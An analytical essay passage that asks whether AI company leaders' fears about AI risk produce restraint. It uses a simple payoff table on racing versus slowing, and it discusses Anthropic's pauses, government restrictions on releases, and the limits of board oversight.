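The argument that leaders' beliefs about AI risk lead to safeguards rests mainly on Anthropic. Its leaders said they feared losing control of AI, and the company then delayed a model, moved staff and paused releases, though no public disaster had forced it to. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's S-1 as showing that it would not slow down on its own. Critics could reply that the same leaders had held these beliefs for years while building more powerful models as fast as they could.

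Competition may explain why sincere concern produced so little restraint for so long. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Suppose a worried board faces one rival and gives each outcome an invented score, with higher scores being better.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows | 4 | 1 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

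The board would most like both companies to slow down. But if its company slows alone, the rival builds the dangerous model anyway and takes the customers. If p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is therefore better only if p is more than one half.

An unworried board might swap the 4 and the 3, because it would most like to race while its rival slows. Slowing would then be worth 1 + 2p and racing 2 + 2p, so racing would always be better. In this example, concern about AI changes what the board is willing to do only if it trusts its rival. That would explain why several chief executives could endorse an industry-wide slowdown within a day without slowing down much themselves.

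Amodei argues that a developer can change what its rivals do. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. If he is right, restraint at one company raises p for the others. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens but objects that a leading developer also makes its rivals race faster, and that the standard they are copying is still far too low.

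The example treats slowing as all or nothing, whereas real companies can slow a little. A company loses less from a six-week delay than from a year's delay, so a worried company might try the shorter one without knowing what its rivals will do. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with that. It acted alone, but only on a scale that lets it keep competing, and it asked for laws to make everyone else slow down too.

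Boards may also matter less than either account implies. Parekh recounts that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Governments and chief executives made the most visible decisions to hold back models in 2026, and no public record shows a board overruling a chief executive who wanted to release one. Amodei wants the government to have permanent power to block training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, arguing that companies can't be trusted to weigh the risks of their own work accurately.

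This last explanation fits the public record best, though partly because boards work in private. Directors may have influenced Anthropic's decision by keeping a chief executive who was willing to make it. They can also ask questions that change a plan before anyone announces it. But a board that can choose a cautious chief executive may still be unable to restrain one who is not. OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that it is hard to remove a chief executive whom the staff support.

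Anthropic's planned restart in January could provide better evidence if the company published the security and alignment conditions for starting the run and said whether the directors elected by the Trust had to agree that those conditions had been met. Outsiders could then see whether the board had any say. OpenAI's safety committee could even more easily disclose how many releases it has delayed since the restructuring, since it would not need to describe any models.
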